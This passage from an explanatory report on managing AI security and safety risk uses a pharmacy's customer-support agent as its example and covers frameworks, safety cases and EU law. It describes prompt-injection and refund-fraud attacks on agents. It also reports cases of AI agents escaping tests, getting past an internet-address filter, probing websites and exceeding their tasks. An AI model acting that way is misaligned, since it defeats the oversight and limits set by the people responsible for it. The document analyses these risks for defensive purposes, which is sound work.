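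They also answer people who want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for AI flaws. They reply that the vulnerabilities of AI systems are not different in kind, even if the systems may be, but they assert this more than they argue for it. A better argument in the same paper is that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. The defences against prompt injection that hold up best work this way. So people who understand models and people who understand systems should do the work together, which both camps could accept.

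### What to keep, change and add

Sorted by how much each practice has to change, the pharmacy's list looks like this.

| Practice | Status | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| System diagram with trust boundaries | Carries over | The model and its tools are ordinary components |
| Least privilege | Carries over | Lookups return only the confirmed customer's orders |
| Limits in ordinary software | Carries over | A cap on refunds per order and per day |
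| Password storage, patches, logs | Carries over | The same rules as for the web shop |
| STRIDE | Needs changing | The agent joins the adversaries, and any text may be able to use its rights |
| Security tests | Needs changing | The team measures a success rate and repeats the tests when the provider changes the model |
| Red-teaming | Needs changing | One exercise covers the servers, the tools and hostile emails |
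| Vulnerability reports | Needs changing | Prompt injection is a lasting class, and each working route is a separate flaw |
| Supplier checks | Needs changing | The team writes down what it assumes about the provider's training data |
| Approval by two people | Needs changing | A second copy of the model doesn't count as a person |
| Tests under obstruction | New | Testers give the agent claims that it can't settle within its limits |
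| Search for backdoors | New | Only the provider can do this, since the pharmacy has no weights |
| Checks for made-up answers and unequal treatment | New to security teams | The head pharmacist and the complaints office take part |

Some of these placements are debatable. Supporters of continuity could call tests under obstruction a kind of stress test, and differences in how customers are treated have long concerned lawyers. Sinha and colleagues, who propose the change to vulnerability reports, point out that security catalogues already distinguish general weaknesses from particular flaws, so even this change has a precedent.

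The practices that carry over are also the cheapest to implement, and they limit the damage from several threats at once. A cap on refunds per order stops the split refund and reduces the losses from the hidden instruction, the false claim to be a manager and the touching story. The pharmacy should set such limits before it switches the agent on. Sinha and colleagues observe that AI systems, unlike the internet's routing, are not yet tied to insecure designs. A single company may have only a few months before its staff and customers depend on whatever the agent was allowed to do at the start.

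## Managing risk when a flaw cannot be patched

A cap on refunds limits how much the pharmacy can lose to a successful fraud, but the flaw remains. The agent still can't reliably tell a customer's complaint from a fraudster's instruction. Conventional security work aims first to remove a flaw, and a good patch brings the risk from that flaw close to zero. When a flaw can't be patched, the team has to accept that some attacks will succeed, decide how much harm it can bear, and build the system to keep harm below that level. The risk that remains after these protections is called residual risk.

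### Five hundred hostile emails

The formula for an agent's lapses also applies to attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the agent falls for 0.5 percent of hostile emails and the pharmacy receives ten a day, or 500 in 50 days. The chance that the agent resists all 500 is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent.

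| Success rate per email (p) | At least one success in 50 days | At least one success in 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 2.5% | 22% |

Making the agent ten times more resistant gives the pharmacy about ten times as long before an attack is likely to succeed. Limiting the damage from each attack can reduce losses more. At the original rate, 2.5 of the 500 emails succeed on average. If one successful email can trigger refunds totaling 6,000 euros on 40 orders, the pharmacy can expect to lose 15,000 euros in 50 days. If ordinary software limits each email to one refund of up to 200 euros, the expected loss is at most 500 euros. To reduce the loss as much without that limit, the pharmacy would need a model 30 times more resistant.

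Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. In Anthropic's tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had a 3.1 percent success rate per attempt. The formula gives a 38 percent chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts, but the measured figure was 20 percent. This is probably because attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others, so many repeated attempts were wasted.

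The formula underestimates the risk if the attacker learns from failures, because each attempt is better than the last. An email that works once will probably keep working until someone at the pharmacy notices. A limit per email does little against 200 copies of the same email, so the pharmacy also needs a limit per day.

### Layers that fail together

Designers of nuclear plants and computer networks cope with imperfect protections by using several at once, an approach called defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for advanced AI because such systems are complex, can fail in unpredictable ways and could do great harm.

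Suppose the pharmacy puts two filters in front of its agent, and each misses 5 percent of hostile emails. The share that gets past both is 5 percent multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the emails the first one missed.

| Second filter's miss rate on emails that the first missed | Share that gets past both | Average number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.25% | 1.25 |
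| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 5% | 25 |

The second filter reduces the number of hostile emails twentyfold in the first case and not at all in the last. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent in every row, so the pharmacy can't find out which row applies by testing the filters separately and has to test the second filter on emails that got past the first. Filters trained on the same public collections of attacks will probably miss the same emails, and an attacker who knows about both filters can look for an email that gets past both.

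Ee and colleagues describe a case in which one event disabled several layers of protection. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Multiplying the four mechanisms' small failure rates together would have greatly underestimated the danger, because the failures were not independent.

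Agents that check other agents have the same weakness, so Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on such checks as the main safeguard. They consider human review, limits built into hardware and formal verification more independent. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property under all conditions. For example, engineers could prove that a network never lets an agent send out more than a set amount of data, whatever the agent has read. But the proof covers only that property, and producing such proofs has always taken a lot of skilled work. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make proofs cheaper to produce.

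### Harm without an attacker

Limits and filters still do not address the made-up dosage or the unfair treatment of customers who misspell words. The pharmacy's STRIDE analysis missed both because neither needs an attacker. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) traces this kind of gap to the different purposes of security, which protects a system from its environment, especially adversaries, and safety, which protects the environment, including people, from the system. A threat model serves security, so a team that uses nothing else will overlook harms that the system causes by itself.

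Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, but it appeared as a preprint only in 2026. Her examples are models such as GPT-3, but the distinction does not depend on them. She defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk as a hazard combined with its probability and severity. A threat concerns confidentiality, integrity or availability, and can count as one kind of hazard. A safety assessment can therefore often include a threat model, but a threat model cannot cover most hazards.

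Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment. In her view, a statement of what people want from a system is a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. For instance, a self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross into a lane if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. Many alignment researchers would reply that avoiding harm is part of what they want from a system. Khlaaf answers that even a well-meant specification needs its own risk assessment, because complex systems have failures that nobody intended or foresaw.

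In cybersecurity, a red-team exercise tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers often use "red-teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. A customer who reads that a model has passed red-teaming may wrongly conclude that someone has tested the developer's defences.

### Stating where a system is meant to work

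A safety assessor can't list everything that might go wrong with a model that people can use for almost any purpose. Khlaaf's solution is to borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where developers use it to describe the conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

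Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing the domain of an AI system. For the pharmacy's agent, they might look like this.

| Category | The pharmacy's entries |
|---|---|
| Application | Questions about orders in a health business, but no medical advice |
| Users and other people involved | Customers, people for whom they order medicines, staff who check refunds |
| Vector, the part of the system through which harm arises | Emails, attachments, order records, replies |
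| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, health status |
| Assets | Customer data, refund money, staff time |

The assessors consider what could go wrong where the categories meet. For example, a customer who reads the shop's language poorly might mistake a reply about a parcel for advice about a dose. The assessors then rate each hazard on a grid with four levels of severity and five of frequency, choose measures to reduce the risk, and rate it again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk is left. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier misses tumours on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent such patients. She rates this hazard critical in severity and probable in frequency. A threat model would include it only if someone had tampered with the data.

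A stated domain helps only if something keeps the system inside it. The pharmacy's agent will read any email, including one that asks how many tablets a child may take. A filter for such questions will miss some of them, so ordinary software could also hold every reply that contains a number followed by "mg" or "tablets" until a pharmacist has read it. This check is cruder but more dependable. Khlaaf's method also creates a lot of work because it calls for a separate assessment of each intended use. The developer of a general model can't foresee every use, so much of this work will fall to companies like the pharmacy.

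### Average cases and worst cases

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) draws nearly the same distinction as Khlaaf, but focuses more on making sure that nobody leaves out either discipline than on fitting one inside the other. In 2014, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration had to tell makers of medical devices to consider cybersecurity, although a risk management framework for safety was already in place. Qi and colleagues also found that one of Meta's 2023 technical reports on its language models used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

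They also identify a mathematical difference. Ordinary training, which looks for a model f with a low average loss, suits someone concerned with accidents. Someone concerned with attackers assumes that an adversary will make the most damaging change δ to each input, from a set Δ of possible changes, and minimises the loss after that change:

min_f (1/n) Σᵢ max_(δ ∈ Δ) ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

As Qi and colleagues point out, a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. Suppose a rare combination of words makes the pharmacy's agent pay a refund twice. If one email in a million contains it by chance, the pharmacy will see this about once in nine years at 300 emails a day. A fraudster who discovers the combination can put it in every email. This complicates Khlaaf's idea of treating a threat as a kind of hazard. An assessor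 can correctly rate an accidental double refund as improbable, but that rating would be wrong for fraud, so the hazard needs a separate entry for each.

The two aims can also conflict. Training a model on hostile examples makes it more robust against attacks but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. An agent that learned to distrust unusual emails would probably reject more of the honest claims sent by people who write unusually. A team that thinks only about determined attackers may also dismiss a simple measure that prevents many accidents. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, or hidden marks in AI-generated text or images. Someone who wants to deceive people can often remove them, but people can still use them to identify AI-generated content in the many cases where nobody has tried to remove them.

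### What the NIST frameworks provide

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides risk management into four functions.

- **Govern** covers responsibilities, rules and the amount of risk an organisation will accept. The pharmacy names a person who answers for the agent.
- **Map** covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. The pharmacy's operational design domain belongs here.
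- **Measure** covers tests and monitoring. The pharmacy tracks how many hostile emails succeed, and whether the agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others.
- **Manage** covers what to do about the risks, in order of importance. The pharmacy sets its refund limits, prepares for incidents, and switches the agent off if the risk is too high.

Ee and colleagues compare three ways of organising such work: by function, by stage of development, and by attackers' methods. They advise developers of advanced AI to start with functions, using NIST's framework and its supplementary guidance, because this approach was the most detailed of the three in 2023. They concede that organising by function can make it hard to set priorities or to tell whether the protections cover all the threats. They also applied the first two approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies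 made in July 2023, and found gaps that included governance practices, reviews before release that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after release.

Even so, the framework lacked a detailed list of measures. NIST's general catalogue for cybersecurity contains about 1,000 controls, and in 2023 Ee and colleagues knew of no equivalent for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST has since begun to adapt that catalogue to AI systems. The profile itself, a preliminary draft, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Even a pharmacy with no AI of its own would need the third. For each area, the draft sets priorities under the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions: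 Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

The profile is not finished. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and in mid-November it was still reviewing comments. By then NIST had renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The profile covers cybersecurity, so an organisation still needs the broader AI framework for harms such as the wrong dosage.

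Gekker and colleagues think general frameworks like NIST's provide a strong foundation but too little guidance on systems that take many steps, remember earlier ones and gain new tools. They sketch seven components of a framework for agents.

| Component | What it involves for agents | Example from the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permitted tools and decisions, and when a person must step in | Questions about doses go to the pharmacist |
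| Risk identification | Whole sequences of actions as well as single outputs | Two permitted refunds that together exceed the limit |
| Testing | Conflicting goals, hostile interference, missing information | A claim that the agent can't settle within its limit |
| Control design | New abilities that trigger a review | Permission to change delivery addresses |
| Monitoring | Live checks, with ways to withdraw rights and undo actions | Software suspends refunds after an unusual hour |
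| Accountability | Records of who authorised which permissions | The log names the employee who raised the limit |
| Evaluation | Affected people help to define acceptable risk | Customers have a say in how their records are used |

The second row is the most useful addition, because a team that checks each refund separately will approve both halves of a refund that has been split in two. Gekker and colleagues call the components notional and do not report testing them in an organisation.

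### Thresholds and safety cases

The fourth row of that table is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an organisation must review a system, add protections or stop. For an agent, Gekker and colleagues suggest milestones such as changing a system's configuration or creating more agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published policies with thresholds for whole models. A company that sets its thresholds early decides what to do before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

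According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so the threshold affected its work before the tests were conclusive. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. Crossing a threshold therefore need not end a project, but much depends on whether the added protections are good enough.

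In a safety case, the developer must answer that question with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. The pharmacy could write a four-part safety case for its refunds.

1. **Claim.** The agent can't cost the pharmacy more than 1,000 euros a day.
2. **Argument.** Every refund passes through payment software that rejects anything above this total.
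3. **Evidence.** The pharmacy keeps the software's code, its test results, and a list of permissions showing that the agent's account can't change the limit.
4. **Assumption.** The agent has no other way to reach the payment service.

A critical reader would question the assumption first. A similar assumption about internet access was false in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and a safety case would have required someone to show evidence for it.

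The pharmacy would find it much harder to argue that its agent never makes up a dosage. Khlaaf explains that many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as code analysis and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to machine learning models. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A convincing safety case will therefore rely mostly on the software and people around the model. It also needs a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving it, since the developer who writes it usually wants to release the system.

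### Playbooks and pauses

An incident playbook sets out who does what when a protection fails. Gekker and colleagues say that existing procedures cover data leaks reasonably well but mostly don't cover stolen or altered models, manipulated inputs or misaligned behaviour. Their experts rated incident response fairly low for importance, but it ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The pharmacy's playbook might read as follows.

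1. Any employee who suspects a problem may switch off the agent's refund and email tools without asking a manager.
2. A programmer cancels the agent's passes, saves the logs, and looks for scheduled jobs that could continue without it.
3. The pharmacy informs the model's provider, who can cut off access, return to an earlier version of the model, or restrict what agents may do with it.
4. The manager decides whom else to tell, unless the law already requires a notice.
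5. The agent starts again only after the team has repeated the attack in a test and it has failed.

The first step matters because the person who notices a problem often has no authority to interrupt the business. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate such incidents, so that staff discover any confusion about who has that authority before a real one happens. The last step guards against a hasty restart like OpenAI's in July, when its agents found new ways out within days.

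Switching a system off is the most reliable of these measures, because the organisation doesn't have to understand the cause first. But the organisation loses the use of the system, and the flaw remains. OpenAI stopped work on a much larger scale after the breach of Hugging Face. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to deploy, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

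On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

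These decisions show that a company can stop even when a lot of money is at stake. They are weaker evidence that a pause makes the next attempt safe, since the September escape came about three weeks after the large run resumed. A pause is useful to the extent that somebody uses it to find and fix what went wrong, and it is unclear whether two weeks is enough. In September OpenAI set a condition instead of a date, saying it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is better than setting a date, but it leaves the judgement to the company that loses money while it waits. A condition that outsiders could test would be more convincing.

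### When the likelihood is a guess

A common objection to all such methods is that nobody knows how likely an attack is if it has never happened. Some of their proponents largely agree. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem and leaves it outside her paper. She also cites literature that finds security teams' threat scores subjective. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks because hardware parts fail at random and at fairly steady rates, but software fails whenever certain conditions occur, and an attacker can create those conditions on purpose. Qi and colleagues therefore think past data are a poor guide to future attacks. If an assessor marks a new attack as "remote" on a grid, the rating may look like a measurement but be only an opinion.

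Many decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose that restricting the agent's lookups to one confirmed customer costs 2,000 euros a year and prevents a leak that would cost 500,000 euros. The restriction pays for itself if the yearly chance of the leak is above 2,000 / 500,000, or 0.4 percent. Two experts who put that chance at 2 percent and 40 percent can still agree to add the restriction, because both estimates are above 0.4 percent.

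The pharmacy can also assume that an attack succeeds, without estimating how likely that is, and ask whether it could bear the result. With a limit of 1,000 euros a day, it probably could. It could not bear the result if the agent were able to send every customer a wrong dosage, so it should remove that ability no matter how well the model resists attacks.

The objection still applies to harms that are severe and have no natural limit, such as those a much more capable model might cause. Developers could release almost nothing if they assumed that every imaginable attack would succeed. If they rely on estimates instead, the decision depends on whose estimate they use, and one expert may think an event a thousand times more likely than another does. A safety case makes the developer write down the estimate and the reasons for it so that others can challenge them, though it doesn't remove the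 disagreement.

Even a correct estimate of the likelihood would not determine how much risk is acceptable. The pharmacy can decide alone how much of its own money to risk, but its customers would bear most of the harm from a leaked prescription or a wrong dosage. That is a good reason to include them when setting the limit, as Gekker and colleagues recommend.

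## How ethical principles become legal security duties

When a pharmacy decides how well to protect its order records, it weighs its own costs against its own losses. But a leaked prescription mostly hurts other people, and even a careful, error-free decision can expose them to serious harm if it doesn't consider them. Someone therefore has to make the ethical decision about whose harm counts, and the law makes that decision binding.

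### Losses that fall on someone else

Suppose that, of the 500,000 euros a leak through the agent's lookups would cost, 100,000 would fall on the pharmacy, mainly as lost business, and 400,000 on the people whose medicines become known. With c for the yearly cost of restricting the lookups, 2,000 euros, and p for the yearly chance of a leak, the pharmacy gains from the restriction only if

p · L_own > c

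Everyone together gains if

p · (L_own + L_others) > c

If p is 1 percent, restricting the lookups would cost the pharmacy 2,000 euros and spare it an expected loss of 1,000, so it leaves them open. The expected loss to everyone combined is 5,000 euros, which makes the restriction worth its cost.

Customers who hear of this can shop elsewhere, which gives the pharmacy some reason to care. But a customer may order medicine for her father, who never chose the pharmacy and cannot take his business elsewhere. Hugging Face likewise had no part in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to its servers. Commercial incentives also fall short at the leading AI companies. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that AI companies "cannot justify commercially".

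An economist could describe all this without mentioning ethics, and would suggest making the pharmacy pay for the harm it causes. Such liability works less well when victims can't trace a leak to its source or when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Measuring harm only in money also implies that a large enough gain can offset any loss. That could justify exposing one patient's diagnosis to save each of 100,000 customers a few euros, a trade that a right to privacy is meant to rule out.

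Rules also have drawbacks. A regulator knows less about the pharmacy's systems than the pharmacy's programmers do, and a uniform duty can make a small business spend money guarding against unlikely harms. These are good reasons to reserve the strictest duties for the most dangerous uses, as the European Union has roughly done.

### From a principle to Article 15

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One idea in the guidelines became a legal duty in three steps.

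1. The group started from the ethical principle that AI should neither cause harm nor make it worse.
2. From this it derived a requirement called technical robustness and safety. It covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability, and the guidelines already named data poisoning as a form of attack.
3. The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned the requirement into Article 15. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

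The legal duty is narrower than the ethical principle. The guidelines were voluntary and addressed everyone who builds or uses AI. Article 15 binds only providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. It also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 15 also reflects the older picture of an attacker, because it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. That description covers a stranger who hides instructions in an email, although the article does not name prompt injection. An agent that finds a password and exceeds its task is not a third party, so a lawyer would have to treat that case as a risk under Article 9 or as a fault within the system, against which Article 15 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible".

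### Five articles and whom they bind

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The pharmacy's support agent probably belongs to neither group. Since 2 August 2026, the pharmacy has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection law also covers its order records. Most of the AI Act's security duties would apply only if the pharmacy used AI for something like screening job applicants.

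The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many duties even for high-risk systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
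| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
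| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 9 is the legal counterpart of the risk management described earlier. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to remove them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must control the risks it cannot remove and tell users about those that remain. It must also test the system against thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from all hazards together, must be "judged to be acceptable".

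The article covers harm to people, not the provider's own losses, so it includes the harm that the pharmacy's calculation left out. But it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a hospital logs a well-designed agent in as an administrator, the provider may have met its duty by warning against this.

**Article 27** applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, who oversees the system, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. STRIDE does not require a security team to identify who is affected. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that only some deployers are covered. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI must make the assessment,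 but a software company that uses the same program need not. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page explains that the duty also covers private organisations that provide services of a public nature, such as healthcare, education or housing. Deployers must notify an authority of the results, but the article does not require them to consult the people affected.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models and "an adequate level" of protection for both the models and their physical infrastructure. This includes protection against theft of the model's weights, though the article does not specify which of RAND's five security levels would be adequate. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European standard exists.

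Under *Article 73*, as published on the European Commission's website, a provider has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could hide the cause. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of loss that occurred in July, when OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had misused and erased their earlier messages in the process.

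The reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, twice as long as Article 73 would allow for a high-risk system in Europe. The 54 days before the discovery would not have counted, so a short deadline does little without a duty to monitor for incidents.

It is also unclear what Article 73 covers at present. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 73. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which incidents a provider would have to report.

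The delay also matters because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the rule could discourage the deeper repairs that AI security needs. For example, rebuilding an old agent to separate instructions from data might bring it under the whole Act.

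### A ban that requires resistance to misuse

The Omnibus also added a prohibition that shows most directly how an ethical principle becomes security work. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market or use an AI system in the EU to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers cited dignity, privacy and protection from violence as their reasons.

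The ban also applies to general image generators whose makers never intended this use. A provider breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material without major technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, providers should also anticipate attempts to bypass these measures and should correct misuse once they observe it. Jailbreak resistance was previously a matter of company policy, but for this material it is now a condition of market access.

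Under the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard seems sensible for a flaw that nobody can patch. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

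### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros.

So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, covering outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, among other topics. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying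 that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the requests as an investigation. That seems premature, because a month later Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to support full enforcement.

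There may first be a legal dispute over whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers say it does not. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The wording of Article 55 partly supports each side. It includes risks from a model's development, but it binds "providers", a term tied to placing a model on the market, and most of the trouble in July came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If the lawyers are right, the Act could exclude the period before release, when a model is most dangerous.

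### Other legal routes

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of old models and data, and unlike Article 15, it names indirect prompt injection. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and, by January 2026, a European standard, EN 304 223. The pharmacy could use it today as a checklist, and a customer could write it into a contract. But the standard was not written for the AI Act, so following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with Article 15. It also covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help the pharmacy find customers its agent treats unfairly.

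In the United States, binding duties have come from individual states. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. That deadline is much shorter than the EU's usual 15 days, but the law covers only a few developers.

Illinois has written audits into law. An audit can catch what a developer's own report leaves out if the auditor is independent and knows what to examine. Without good protocols, however, two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among their priorities, which suggests that good ones are still missing.

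A national committee for cybersecurity standards published China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework is guidance, and separate laws and regulations create the binding duties. Its first version listed attacks on models in the same catalogue as discrimination and the loss of human control, which it classed as ethical risks. The shared catalogue avoids the European division between cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but it doesn't settle whose interests prevail when public order and individual rights conflict.

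The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the least legal force because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. A company that broke its promise would risk little beyond its reputation. Still, the accord applies to developers that no US federal law requires to hire an auditor.

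These differences are unlikely to disappear. *Filling AI's Cybersecurity Best Practice Gap* (Cozzupoli and Salomon, 2024) argues that countries differ too much on privacy, individual rights and the responsibility of providers for international bodies to agree on shared principles. The article predates most of these rules, but they support its argument. They require similar technical measures everywhere but protect different interests and impose different penalties.

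### Logs that protect and expose

Investigators need logs to find out what an agent did. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems listed in Annex III to record events automatically. Their providers and deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

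At 300 emails a day, a six-month log of the pharmacy's incoming mail would hold about 54,000 emails, many of which name a medicine. The log would be as useful to a thief as the order database. Deleting entries after 30 days would reduce the danger but also destroy evidence of breaches that are discovered later. OpenAI, for example, discovered the Medicare breach after 54 days.

The pharmacy can ease the conflict by splitting the log. It keeps a record of actions, with the time, the order number and the amount refunded, for six months. It stores the text of the emails separately in encrypted form, lets staff open it only after an incident, and deletes it after three months. This still leaves gaps in both privacy and security, because order numbers lead back to patients, and if an attack is discovered in the fifth month, the email that caused it has already been deleted.

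Checking for discrimination creates the same difficulty. The pharmacy can't tell whether its agent rejects more claims from disabled customers unless it knows who is disabled. The Omnibus now lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or rights. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Nothing requires them to check for bias, so a company that doesn't want to find it can skip the check.

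### Whom to tell about a flaw

People exposed to a flaw deserve to know about it, and so do people at other companies whom attackers may target next. But publishing the details also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw, so by convention the finder waits for a patch before publishing. A weakness such as prompt injection may never be completely patched, and a company could use this as a reason never to disclose it.

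The alternative is to give each group different information. A regulator needs the full account within days. Other developers need the technique but not the victim's name. The people affected need to know what happened to their data, and the public needs to know that the incident occurred. The AI Act already contains parts of this system. Article 55 protects the trade secrets in providers' reports. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the supervisory authority, and the AI Office must publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems it supervises, including names and penalties.

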